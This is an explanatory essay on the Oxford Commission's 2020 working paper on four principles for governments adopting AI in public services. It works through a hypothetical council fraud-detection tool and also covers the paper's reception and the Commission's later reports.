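# "Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance": the Oxford Commission's 2020 paper on government use of AI

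## What is the paper, and what problem did it set out to solve?

*Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (2020), by Lisa-Maria Neudert and Philip N. Howard, is a 15-page working paper on how governments should adopt artificial intelligence (AI). It opened the work of the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance (OxCAIGG, or the Commission), which the University of Oxford launched in July 2020 to advise governments on the subject. Neudert and Howard set out four principles for governments using AI in public services: inclusive design, informed procurement, purposeful implementation and persistent accountability.

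"Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" is a self-described "thinkpiece", offered as an agenda for the Commission's next eighteen months. That description is fair, since the paper has no new data and the discussion of each principle ends with a series of open questions. The word "principles" is a little loose, because the introduction presents the same four items as policy challenges. The Commission made its formal recommendations only in December 2021, in its final report, *AI in the Public Service*.

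The paper dates from July 2020. The cover gives 28 July, as does the Commission's own entry for Neudert and Howard, which numbers the paper 2020.1. Two other sources give later dates. The Oxford Internet Institute's page has December 2020, and the online catalogue Policy Commons has 22 October 2020 and lists the paper at 17 pages instead of 15. But a news report for civil servants, Global Government Forum's *Oxford University launches AI and good governance commission* (2020), described the paper and its four headings on 29 July, and even the report's last update, in September, came before both of those dates. The later dates probably record when somebody uploaded or catalogued a copy.

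### The authors, the Commission and the money

The Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that has studied the social science of the internet since 2001, led the Commission. Howard directed the Institute and chaired the Commission. Neudert, then a doctoral student at the Institute, was the Commission's secretary. Both came to the subject from research on disinformation and political communication, and the paper relies mostly on other people's studies of how public administration works.

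The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's launch announcement, *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), named nine commissioners from universities, government, law and business, including Howard. Among the others were Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton; Yuichiro Anzai, chair of Japan's Council for Artificial Intelligence Strategy; Baroness Shields, a former British minister for internet safety who ran the company BenevolentAI; and Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles. Neudert and Howard cite Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* on how technology can entrench inequality.

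The commissioners had different views of AI. In the announcement, Noble said it was no foregone conclusion that any of these products should persist indefinitely, while the solicitor Howard Rosen thought AI might raise confidence in government by removing human error. The disclaimer in the 2020 paper allows for such differences. It attributes the opinions to the Commission but says they do not necessarily reflect the views of the University or of individual commissioners, so the paper cannot be taken as a text that all nine commissioners had agreed on. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation paid for the Commission's work.

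### Government AI in the middle of a pandemic

Neudert and Howard wrote during the first months of COVID-19, when governments were rushing to release contact-tracing apps, which help find people who have been near an infected person. In early April, The Intercept (2020) reported that coronavirus tracking was already growing around the world, and that privacy advocates did not think the health crisis had to become a civil liberties crisis.

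Howard and Neudert (2020) had already taken a position on this in May, in a TechCrunch article titled *AI can battle coronavirus, but privacy shouldn't be a casualty*. They conceded that short-term risks to privacy arguably matter less when lives are at stake. In return, they wanted a pact that every AI application built for the emergency would end up as a public one, with its data in the hands of public health researchers, and that the public would be able to audit tracking systems and switch them off.

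The July paper extends the same worry from the pandemic to government in general. In the foreword, Howard writes that COVID-19 had "supercharged" the pressure for surveillance and data collection. But the paper warns against delay as well as haste, arguing that democratic governments risk missing real benefits through indecision while authoritarian ones press ahead. It concedes that governments less concerned with privacy had used AI against the virus "with some success", but it doesn't name them or give any measure of that success, so this part of the case for urgency is thin.

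Neudert and Howard also write that existing frameworks for buying and introducing technology were "no longer fit for purpose", and that guidelines for AI in public service remained underdeveloped. This was only partly true by the time they published. Seven weeks earlier, on 8 June, the UK Government had issued its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020). On the same day the World Economic Forum (2020), which had helped to develop them, announced a toolkit for public buyers in other countries. The British guidelines tell departments to examine their data before going to market, to avoid systems that nobody can explain, and to plan for testing over a system's whole life. They provide much of the guidance that Neudert and Howard describe as underdeveloped, but the paper does not cite them.

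Still, the UK Government called its text the first guidance of its kind. It was written for central departments, and other public bodies could choose whether to follow it. It would be fairer to complain that rules for buying AI had only just begun to appear and were advisory, though for a local council in July 2020 that may have been little different from having no rules.

### The terms, and the fourteen areas of use

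Neudert and Howard switch between "AI", "machine learning" and "algorithmic systems" without defining any of them. An algorithm is a set procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a formula for calculating benefits by hand. The UK Government's guidelines define AI as digital technology that can perform tasks commonly thought to require intelligence, and machine learning as the branch of AI in which a system gets better at a task through experience. That experience usually comes from training data, which are past examples such as old case files and their outcomes. The software derives rules from these examples, so if past officials treated a group unfairly, the rules tend to reproduce that unfairness.

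A black box is a system whose users, and the people it is used to judge, cannot see or explain how it turns inputs into outputs. The supplier may keep the method secret, or the method may be too complex to follow. A human-in-the-loop is a person who trains, tests and supervises an automated system and steps in when its results look wrong.

*Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (2020) defines good governance "at its simplest" as the capacity of public bodies to serve the public good efficiently, effectively and sustainably. This definition is narrower than the paper's argument needs, because an agency could meet it while treating a small minority badly or refusing to explain itself. The paper's demands for equal treatment and accountability come from "democratic values", which it invokes throughout but never lists. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*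 (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) counts equity, legitimacy and accountability among the features that uphold good governance.

To show how far AI reaches into government, Neudert and Howard set out fourteen areas of "present and potential" use.

| Area | Examples in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|
| Law enforcement and courts | Predicting crimes; automating decisions on sentencing |
| Social services | Helping with welfare, immigration and asylum decisions; detecting fraud |
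| Health care | Diagnosis, triage, predicting outbreaks |
| COVID-19 | Contact tracing, outbreak models, enforcing lockdowns |
| Surveillance | Analysing footage to detect people and activities |
| Defence and security | Threat detection, intelligence analysis, autonomous drones |
| Hiring | Matching candidates to jobs; reading faces in interviews |
| Education | Personalised materials, remote teaching |
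| Citizen-government contact | Chatbots, appointments, directing requests |
| Social media and web | Spotting emergencies; moderating content |
| Environment | Predicting pollution and hazards |
| Smart cities | Planning infrastructure and maintenance |
| Mobility | Self-driving vehicles, traffic forecasts |
| Logistics | Warehouse automation, shipping routes |

The list is usefully broad, but it names no systems or countries and doesn't show which uses were running in 2020 and which were only ideas. It also makes no distinction between a tool that books appointments and one that helps set prison terms. Rystrøm and colleagues make a related objection to sorting AI by field of use, which is that two systems under one label can differ greatly in how far anyone can explain them, how bias enters them and who answers for them.

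### From the street to the algorithm

The theoretical part of the paper is a few paragraphs on who holds power inside a bureaucracy. It starts from Bovens and Zouridis's 2002 study of two Dutch public services, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, which describes how street-level officials lost their discretion. Street-level officials, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion in deciding their cases.

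Dutch officials who awarded student grants once judged each applicant's talent and need. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could also pay for a degree. The officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and under a 1986 law clerks only typed in the forms. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Speeding fines changed faster. From 1990 cameras recorded most offences and a central agency's computers sent out the fines, regardless of the driver's reasons.

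Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this development a system-level bureaucracy. Nobody there handles individual cases, but system designers, lawyers and IT experts still exercise discretion when they decide how to turn a vague phrase in a statute into code. In the student grants system, they coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

Neudert and Howard describe this as a move, over the last century, from local and neighbourhood services to national and more centralised offices. Bovens and Zouridis, whose 2002 study is their source, instead described the power to decide moving from case officers to designers. The Dutch grants office they studied had belonged to a national ministry from the start. They did write that centralisation both encourages automation and follows from it, so the retelling has some basis. But it leaves out the question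 they thought most pressing, which was who checks the designers. That question is harder to answer when the designers work for an outside supplier.

"Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" describes the next stage as a shift to the "algorithm level". It does not define the phrase, but the typology by Rystrøm and colleagues helps to explain it. In systems like the Dutch ones, people wrote the rules, and an expert could in principle find the rule that decided a case. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and if it is a black box, even experts cannot properly inspect them. At that point the designers also lose control of the decision. The boundary is blurred in practice, since thousands of hand-written rules can also interact in ways that nobody can follow.

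*Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* says that officials at the algorithm level could either lose or gain power. Front-line staff may lose more of their autonomy, and so may managers, who will struggle to understand the system's decisions. Or officials may gain power, because somebody has to evaluate and control the automation. Here the paper draws on *Algorithmic bureaucracy* (2019), a conference paper by Thomas Vogl and three colleagues on local government in the United Kingdom. Vogl's group thought the effects could be positive where explainable algorithms make staff more competent, and where algorithms handle institutional and policy complexity much better than people can. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether officials understand the algorithms they use, a concern shared by the four principles.

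The fuller study followed the Commission's paper in November 2020. Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, used a survey, interviews and desk research, and found British local authorities at an early stage of adoption. Some tools stay with front-line staff, and where decisions do move up to the system level, several groups contribute to the design. The study does not describe a hierarchy with the algorithm at the top. Neudert and Howard were probably wise to leave the outcome open. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) assumes that what an algorithmic system does in government depends on the institution around it and not on its technical properties.

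For citizens the authors are gloomier. They expect three consequences, and give each a sentence and a reference or two.

People may receive arbitrary decisions that they cannot effectively contest, because they do not understand the system and the law gives them too little remedy. On this point the paper cites a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, which argued that European data protection law contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Such a right might not solve the problem, because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the available explanations of black-box systems only approximate how the system reached its result.

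Algorithms may also disadvantage groups that anti-discrimination law does not protect. These laws typically list protected characteristics, such as sex or race, but a system trained on data can sort people by any pattern it finds, including ones no legislator thought of. Protected groups can also be harmed, even without machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

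Responsibility also becomes unclear. When a decision is wrong, the fault might lie with the official who relied on the system, the agency that installed it or the company that built it, and Neudert and Howard argue that existing accountability rules cannot settle which. Their reasoning is plausible, but they give no cases of any of the three consequences, and the paper does not show how often they occurred.

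Many public bodies, especially local ones, were unsure how to deal with AI. "Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" warns that without guidelines they could end up buying unsuitable products from consultants and IT firms, or building poor ones themselves. The four principles address this problem in the order an agency would meet it, from designing a system to buying it, introducing it and checking it afterwards.

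## What does each of the four principles ask of a government, and why?

To illustrate the principles, suppose a local council wants software to help it find fraud in housing benefit claims. The tool scores each new claim based on past fraud investigations and flags those with the highest scores. A fraud officer then decides which flagged claims to investigate. Neudert and Howard don't use this example, and all details and figures about the council below are hypothetical.

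### Inclusive design

Neudert and Howard start with bias, which can enter a system through its data. The data may include too few people from some group, or describe them inaccurately, so that the system makes more mistakes about them. The data may also accurately record an injustice. Their example is an algorithm that sets credit limits. Credit systems have historically favoured men, so an algorithm that learns from past lending may discriminate against women.

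Collecting more data helps when a group is missing from it, but does little for the woman asking for credit, because more old lending decisions would only repeat the same preference. Deleting the column that records sex may not solve the problem either, because other details about a person can serve as proxies for sex, as Leslie (2019) warns in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a public sector guide from the Alan Turing Institute.

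Under this principle, agencies should review their data sets for such flaws and correct them. Neudert and Howard are vague about how, suggesting only "parameters" that help a system interpret its data. They also want the public to be able to see how government AI is designed, and they want more diverse design teams, because a handful of US-centric companies with mostly white and male leaders dominate the field. The principle has a simple legal basis, since many democracies have written equal treatment into their constitutions and AI systems have to respect it. The case for diverse teams is weaker, because Neudert and Howard give no evidence for their claim that such teams reduce the risk of bias, and a diverse team using the council's old fraud files would still be working with flawed data.

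"Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" also says that good guidance on bias is widely available but that practice rarely meets it. It cites the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which sets out principles and can't show whether anyone follows them. If the claim is right, it is a problem for the paper's wider argument that governments lack guidelines, because more guidance on bias might also be ignored.

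Suppose the council's past investigators concentrated on a few housing estates. They found more fraud there partly because they looked there more, so the tool learns to treat those addresses as suspicious. Inclusive design would require someone to compare the investigated claims with all claims, and to publish the factors the tool uses.

Even with good data, the council would have to decide what counts as fair. Say it receives 1,000 claims from younger people, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from older people, of which 50 are. In both groups the tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, so it is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal. But it flags 170 younger claimants, 80 of them correctly, and 135 older claimants, 40 of them correctly. A flag is right 47% of the time for younger claimants and 30% of the time for older ones, so an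 older person under investigation is more likely to be innocent than a younger one. The council could equalise those percentages only by letting the tool's error rates differ between the groups.

Leslie lists six formal definitions of a fair outcome, warns that trade-offs between them are unavoidable, and advises project teams to publish a plain statement of the one they chose. Building a system "with everyone in mind", as the 2020 paper puts it, doesn't determine which definition a team should choose. Neudert and Howard leave open broader questions about how policy can guide the use of public and private data, what would help technology reduce inequality, and how to bring more varied voices into design.

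### Informed procurement

The council is buying its tool, so it depends on someone else's design work. Neudert and Howard say an agency should not buy a tool unless it fully understands where the data came from, what the model's outputs are and how the supplier is governed.

They don't spell these out, but the council's case suggests some examples. Its officials would need to know which investigations the supplier used to train the tool, and whether those investigations came from a place with similar residents. They would need to know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only that the claim ranks above most others. They would also want to know who owns the supplier and who in the company answers for mistakes.

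If the supplier kept no record of the cases in its training data, that design failure prevents the council from establishing where the data came from, however well it has trained its buyers. For this reason, Leslie recommends that the project team start a "Dataset Factsheet" early and use it to record where the data came from, how they were processed and whether they represent the population.

Neudert and Howard want agencies to train staff for these purchases and to weigh the risks and benefits, including whether AI offers a solution to the problem. They admit that this is difficult, because algorithms are often proprietary, so buyers can't see how they work, and many governments lack the expertise to assess them anyway. Agencies also have to deal with large technology companies, start-ups and research institutes, or build the skills in-house. Several governments already had rules on matters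 such as data security, but these often missed problems specific to AI. Neudert and Howard leave open how to give officials the necessary skills, which rules would enforce good behaviour, and how government purchasing could help industry build better systems.

A literal "full understanding" before purchase is probably impossible. The UK Government warned buyers in its June 2020 guidelines that the consequences of an AI system often become clear only during deployment. It advised departments to begin an impact assessment at the design stage and return to it at "go/no go" points, and suggested proofs of concept to test a technology before it goes live. The council could run the tool for a few months on old claims whose outcomes it already knows, under a contract that lets it withdraw afterwards. It would probably learn more from this than from the supplier's brochure.

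It would be more realistic to demand a right to find out. Canada's federal departments have one under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which first took effect in April 2019. A department that uses proprietary software must receive every released version. The government keeps the right to test the system when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and can authorise outsiders to review the system, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Neudert and Howard do not cite the directive, although the UK Government had already pointed British buyers to it. If the council signs a contract without such a right, it can get one later only on the supplier's terms, and until then its staff must use a tool they cannot examine.

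### Purposeful implementation

A new tool has to fit into an office that already has staff, computer systems and ways of making decisions. Neudert and Howard ask governments to provide the necessary people and training after buying a tool, and to adapt how they make decisions. They also raise practical matters such as hardware and interoperability, meaning whether the tool can work with existing systems. If officers had to retype every claim to get a score, for example, the council's scores would be of little use.

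Deciding how much to leave to the machine is harder. "Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" mentions software that vets job applications or sorts emergency calls by urgency, and notes that a person often still supervises such systems. But it reports little guidance on when a system may act alone, or on what should happen when an official disagrees with it. It also reports little evidence comparing AI decisions with those made by people, or by AI under human supervision.

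This last admission matters because without such evidence nobody can say how much a human supervisor improves the decisions. Purposeful implementation is also the only one of the four principles for which the paper cites no sources.

There was already reason to doubt that supervision would be enough. Leslie describes automation bias, in which people trust a system because they believe it is objective. They may stop looking for its errors, or follow its result even when other information contradicts it. People can also distrust a system so much that they ignore useful results. A fraud officer who gets forty flags a day, with no idea why the tool raised them, will probably fall into one of these habits. If the council has signed a poor contract that lets the supplier withhold the basis for a score, training can teach officers how to operate the tool but not when to overrule it.

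For the council, purposeful implementation might mean deciding in advance that a flag alone never stops a payment, that the officer makes the final decision, and that the officer records a reason for each decision. These rules are possible answers to questions that Neudert and Howard raise but don't answer: when AI may decide alone, how people and systems should work together, which policy problems AI can solve, and what guidelines would help it fit existing practice.

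Canada had already set rules for how much autonomy a system may have. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sorts systems into four levels by how much their decisions are likely to affect rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems. Systems at levels I and II, where the effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible, may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

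Departments determine a system's level by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Putting an officer in charge doesn't exempt a system, because the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A federal version of the council's tool would therefore probably be covered. The levels are crude, and the person who signs off at level III is still open to automation bias, but officials can at least use the levels to work out what they have to do.

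### Persistent accountability

Neudert and Howard want governments to evaluate AI systems regularly once they are running, for unexpected consequences and for new opportunities. They argue that democratic policymaking has to be accountable to the public even when it uses a black box. They therefore call for transparency about systems, data, processes and outputs, including when an outside supplier owns the algorithm.

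Governments and suppliers should also have to disclose system updates, major bug fixes and security breaches. This is one of the paper's most concrete demands, and it is sensible because an update can change which claims the council's tool flags, so an audit of January's version may reveal little about the version in use in June. The other suggestions are looser. External audits and logs of system activity are "potential tools", and governments "could also consider" peer review and open source, which means publishing the code for others to inspect.

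"Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" suggests that explanations might come in tiers. Anyone who operates a tool should understand its basic functions without technical training, while the government's own technology experts need a deeper understanding. In the council these would be the fraud officer and perhaps somebody in the IT department. The tiers leave out the claimant, which is surprising given the paper's concern about citizens who can't contest decisions, although they are offered only as an example. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments, at the higher impact levels, to give a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies somebody a benefit.

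Neudert and Howard add that AI systems should "at all times" make clear how and why a model performed as it did. This is hard to promise, given one of the sources they cite. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argued that most methods of explaining a black box build a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model can be reliable for cases close to the one being explained but misleading about the system as a whole. They compare it to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for much everyday engineering but not at very large or very small scales.

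Engineers know roughly where Newton's laws stop working, but a benefits claimant doesn't know where an explanation of the council's tool stops applying. Suppose the tool flags a claim, and the explanation is that the claimant recently moved house. That may be accurate for this claim, even if a move would hardly change the score for someone with a different income. An officer who concludes that the tool generally flags people who have moved would be wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred explanations that people can question, including ones that show what would have led to a different result.

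An evaluation also depends on the records and data from earlier stages. If the council's officers never recorded their reasons, an auditor can count the flags but can't tell whether anyone exercised judgment. If they investigated only flagged claims, nobody knows how much fraud the tool missed. If the supplier then retrains the tool on those investigations, the data will repeat the old concentration on a few estates, and the tool will treat it as new evidence against them. Checking a random sample of unflagged claims would help with much of this, but somebody has to plan for it before the launch.

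The open questions here are which transparency systems to require, what tools and standards accountability needs, how to measure the social impact of AI, and what audits of that impact would look like. The paper therefore recommends auditing without yet defining an important part of it.

### Thresholds, refusals and conflicts

The order of the principles makes them fairly easy for officials to use. A council writing a tender can find relevant questions under procurement. But the order also has a drawback, because accountability comes last, and an evaluation in December can't prevent the council from wrongly investigating somebody in March. Leslie gives priority to accountability before launch and treats correction afterwards as a necessary fallback.

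The paper is also inconsistent about whether its principles describe problems or impose duties. The executive summary presents each principle as a list of "issues", while the main text states firmly what governments must do. Hardly any of these duties come with a threshold. "Regularly" could mean every month or every five years, and the paper doesn't specify how much bias would be too much.

The principles also don't specify who should act. Most duties fall on "governments" or "public agencies", apart from a few for suppliers. In the council, that could mean the buyer, the head of benefits or the elected councillors, and each could reasonably assume one of the others had checked the data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible, unless the head of the department names somebody else. A level III system also needs the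 department head's approval before it can operate, and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's.

The most serious gap is that the paper has no rule for when to refuse AI. Neudert and Howard ask governments to assess where AI can be used "to begin with", but they put this under implementation, by which time the council has paid for its tool. They raise a similar question earlier, under procurement, but don't say what answer should stop the purchase.

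Leslie, whom the paper cites on procurement, is firmer. He wants teams to decide whether a project is ethically permissible when they first define the problem. He also writes that if a model uses social or demographic data and is too complex for anyone to confirm that its inferences don't discriminate, the team should choose a more transparent one. The council's tool could well fail that test. Within the Commission, Noble had also raised the idea of refusal, saying at the launch that such technologies need not persist.

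The principles can also conflict, and the paper does not rank them. It calls for openness about proprietary algorithms, but also for governments to work with a wide range of suppliers, some of whom may not bid if they have to reveal their methods. Checking the council's tool for bias against an ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which claimants may not want to give. An explanation that helps an honest claimant challenge a flag may also help a fraudster avoid one.

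Neudert and Howard cite guidance by the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that already offered some help with these conflicts. One part of that guidance, the ICO's *Benefits and risks*, is now under review because of a change in the law. It tells organisations to be as open as possible by default and to justify and document any limits. The ICO thinks explanations won't normally expose trade secrets, because they don't require revealing source code. It accepts a stronger case for withholding information in fraud detection, but still wants organisations to explain as much of the reasoning as they can. The council could follow this advice by telling claimants what kinds of information the tool uses while keeping the exact weights secret. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance later proposed an arbitral body for disputes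 that the parties can't settle, including those over intellectual property.

Neudert and Howard would probably answer that they never meant to settle such things. They call their framework "a starting point for policy action", and the wording in Oxford's web summary of the paper is "a starting point for policy work and research". At the launch, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance promised a series of reports on the questions they had raised.

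This answer is fair on thresholds, since "Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance" openly asks when AI may decide alone, although it could have started from the Canadian levels. The answer is only partly convincing on refusal. Near the end, the paper asks under what conditions "we" would want AI to provide public goods, which implies that sometimes we wouldn't, but it doesn't pursue the point. The answer doesn't work on conflicts, because none of the thirteen open questions about the principles is about which one should give way to another.

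## How was the paper received, and what did the Commission do with it?

A few specialist outlets covered the paper in the summer of 2020, mostly by describing it. Global Government Forum ran its story the day after the launch. Its editor, Mia Hunt, closely followed the press release from the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, quoted only Howard and raised no objections. She presented the four principles as conditions for using AI well against COVID-19, a narrower subject than the paper's.

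On 6 August, Public Spend Forum covered the procurement warning in *Public sector needs to set rules around AI procurement*, a short item for people who work in government purchasing. Public Spend Forum described the paper as including recommendations to improve AI procurement in the UK, although the paper is about democratic governments in general and leaves its main procurement questions open. The Living Library, an online collection on innovation in governance, posted Neudert and Howard's summary without comment.

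The Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a blog post published on 27 August, gave the paper its warmest welcome. It applauded the Commission and included an interview with one of its members, Sir Julian King. The Portulans Institute, which follows technology policy, had a link to Oxford, since one of its board members was a senior fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute.

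King, a former British diplomat and European Commissioner, used the interview to expand on parts of the paper. He wanted civil society groups to help design, introduce and independently evaluate AI systems, and said that governments could not deliver public goods without this. Neudert and Howard had asked how to involve more people in design, but had said less about who should evaluate the systems. King also thought technology companies controlled both their data and outsiders' ability to examine their work. He was willing to compromise with them, and preferred a range of flexible arrangements for continuing accountability to a single ideal one. He also discussed that summer's dispute over an algorithm for grading A-levels as a warning about public trust.

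By the interviewer's account, King ended by calling engagement with AI inevitable. That is hard to square with Safiya Noble's remark at the launch.

Limited searches of preprints, medical literature and the open web found no scholarly article or government document from outside the Commission that cites the paper, no sustained critique of it, and no government that had adopted its four principles. The searches probably missed some citations. Accountability and informed buying are common topics in later official guidance, but guidance published before July 2020 covered them too, so similar wording is not evidence of the paper's influence.

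Scholars could easily miss a working paper. *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development* (2022), a review of proposals for governing AI by researchers at the Finnish research centre VTT, was based on a search of nine databases and included only peer-reviewed work, so the Commission's paper would not have qualified.

### Two studies of government projects

Two of the reports the Commission had promised dealt most closely with the questions in its first paper. Doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote both reports, which appeared in April 2021.

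In *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects*, Ramizo (2021) looked at "smart city" projects, which use data and algorithms to manage things like traffic and street lighting. He reviewed the literature twice, first to classify the projects and then to look for good practice. He then questioned senior officials at government technology agencies in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. One agency answered by email.

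Ramizo sorted projects by their importance to government and by the money, expertise and institutional backing behind them. Each combination has its own dangers. Songdo, a South Korean city built on reclaimed land, was important and well funded, and the money kept coming for years even though the city attracted disappointingly few occupants. Ramizo worries that such projects become too big to fail. New Clark City in the Philippines was important but short of resources. Its planners relied on outside consultants for expertise and on private funders for at least 60% of the cost. This reliance makes it harder for officials to resist private interests.

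He concluded from this material that officials should work out whether AI is the right solution, assess a project in several stages, strengthen their bargaining position with suppliers, secure lasting staff and political support, and protect data in ways that earn public trust.

The first two lessons help with the 2020 paper's most serious gap, its lack of any rule for refusing AI. Ramizo wants officials to look for cheaper alternatives before they commit. Jakarta, for example, mapped its floods with free software and residents' tweets instead of installing expensive sensors. He also makes approval depend on a satisfactory pilot and tells planners to decide in advance when they would abandon the project. A Malaysian official explained that his agency ran extensive pilots because replacing an existing system was risky. A council that followed this advice when buying a fraud-detection tool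 would have several chances to stop before it had dismantled its old way of working.

The officials offered practical suggestions about bargaining that Neudert and Howard did not. They suggested that agencies share a blacklist of suppliers that break agreements and combine their orders to get better terms. Ramizo adds that contracts should require technology that works with other companies' products, because an agency tied to one supplier's system loses its bargaining power.

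Ramizo contradicts the earlier paper on one point. Neudert and Howard wanted transparency even where a supplier owns the algorithm. Drawing on his Singapore interview, Ramizo writes that requiring suppliers to reveal their algorithms may not be productive, and that governments should instead make them justify the data they collect. He doesn't cite the 2020 paper or mention the disagreement.

His evidence has limits. The officials were describing their own agencies' work, and he chose agencies with a record of launching such projects. He interviewed no residents or suppliers. The Commission focused on democracies, and Hong Kong isn't one. The lessons are sensible advice from experienced buyers, but the study doesn't show that projects following them do better.

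In *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2021), Vogl estimated that a fifth to a quarter of UK local authorities used some form of AI in 2020, though he warned that the data were too patchy to be definitive. He drew on academic studies, official reports and journalism, including work he had co-written on algorithmic bureaucracy, and conducted no new interviews. According to Fenning's 2026 review, *AI in Local Government*, use has grown since then, but many councils still consider themselves at an early stage.

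Vogl found three common obstacles: poor data, badly defined problems and suppliers who didn't understand the councils they worked for. Projects went better where councils had skilled staff of their own, worked with others and were open about their work.

His best example is a London pilot that tried to predict which properties were houses in multiple occupation (homes shared by several households) so that inspectors could visit them first. Addresses were incomplete and inconsistent across council systems. One borough knew of only about thirty such houses, too few to train a model, and nobody had collected data on properties that definitely weren't shared. The first phase produced no successful predictions. Data scientists at one of the participating councils then built their own model, choosing the variables and properties with the staff who ran the service, and got much better results.

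The case supports informed procurement, but it also shows that a buyer sometimes needs more than knowledge of the product. The London supplier used the data the council gave it but lacked the local knowledge to build a useful model, so someone on the council's side had to supply that knowledge.

This was getting harder, perhaps because councils were facing stronger suppliers after a decade of budget cuts. Councils' spending through the Digital Marketplace, a government website for buying technology, rose from £1.3 million in 2012/13 to £143.6 million in 2019/20. Large companies' share of that spending rose from 25% in 2013/14 to 58%. These figures cover digital services in general, not just AI.

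Vogl therefore asked for compulsory minimum standards for data, suppliers and the way councils define problems. He also asked for money for in-house expertise, a formal system of collaboration and a public platform listing councils' technology projects. Citing the 2020 paper, he wrote that these conditions "broadly align" with its four principles, but the match is loose. His concern about suppliers fits the principle on procurement, and his platform fits the one on accountability. However, his data problems mostly concern missing identifiers and clashing definitions, while the principle on inclusive design is mainly about bias, and none of the principles covers collaboration between councils. Vogl compared his conditions with the principles at the end of his study but didn't test the principles.

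The Commission's other papers covered public attitudes to AI in 142 countries, AI policy in Kenya, the European market for AI-assisted surveillance, and the role of technical standards in the EU's draft AI law.

The two studies received modest attention, including from practitioners who might use their advice. BigDATAwire (2021), a trade publication, reported on Ramizo's, and The Knowledge Exchange, a blog, retold Vogl's housing case. In June 2022, a member of an online network for local government, posting as Watt, shared Vogl's paper in *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, where a comment praised its writing.

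### The principles change their wording

The Commission's final report of December 2021 has a foreword signed by the commissioners as a group, which the 2020 paper lacks, but it keeps the disclaimer about individual views. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance names the four principles as the basis of its work but words them in two different ways.

| | 2020 paper | Summary of the 2021 report | Principles chapter of the 2021 report |
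|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Inclusive | Inclusive | Inclusive |
| Procurement | Informed | Guided by an informed public agency | Transparent |
| Implementation | Purposeful | Purposeful | Informed |
| Accountability | Persistent | Persistently accountable to stakeholders | Accountable |

The change from "informed" to "transparent" procurement matters most. A council could be transparent by publishing every page of a contract, yet still be uninformed because none of its staff understood the tool it was buying. The explanation under the new heading still calls for an assessment of risks and benefits, though, and doesn't call for agencies to publish anything.

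The chapter on implementation largely drops the idea of purpose. It asks for public servants to be trained in bias, explainability, and how systems fit together with each other and with existing decisions. That is useful, but the chapter doesn't address where an agency should use AI in the first place.

The chapter no longer describes accountability as "persistent", although it still calls for monitoring and audits. The commissioners are stricter about black boxes than Neudert and Howard, who insisted on accountability even when a government uses one. The commissioners want AI decisions to avoid "black box" outcomes altogether. Inclusive design keeps its name but changes slightly, and now calls for tools informed by the experience of public sector experts, who are not the people most at risk of exclusion.

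The commissioners give no reason for the changes. The original phrases also appear in the chapter on recommendations, so the most likely explanation is loose editing. It still helps to say which version is meant when quoting "the Oxford principles".

### From principles to institutions

Lists like this one had already drawn a well-known objection. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued statements of principle, and noted that they seemed to agree on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. But he argued that AI development, unlike medicine, lacks common aims and a duty to act in another person's interest, a long professional history with its own norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Agreement on broad principles could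 therefore hide deep political disagreement.

Mittelstadt wrote about AI development in general, a year before the Oxford paper. Public agencies in some ways resemble doctors more than software companies do, because they have legal duties to the public and courts can review what they do. His point about methods applies more directly, since the 2020 paper set hardly any thresholds and didn't say what should happen after a bad evaluation.

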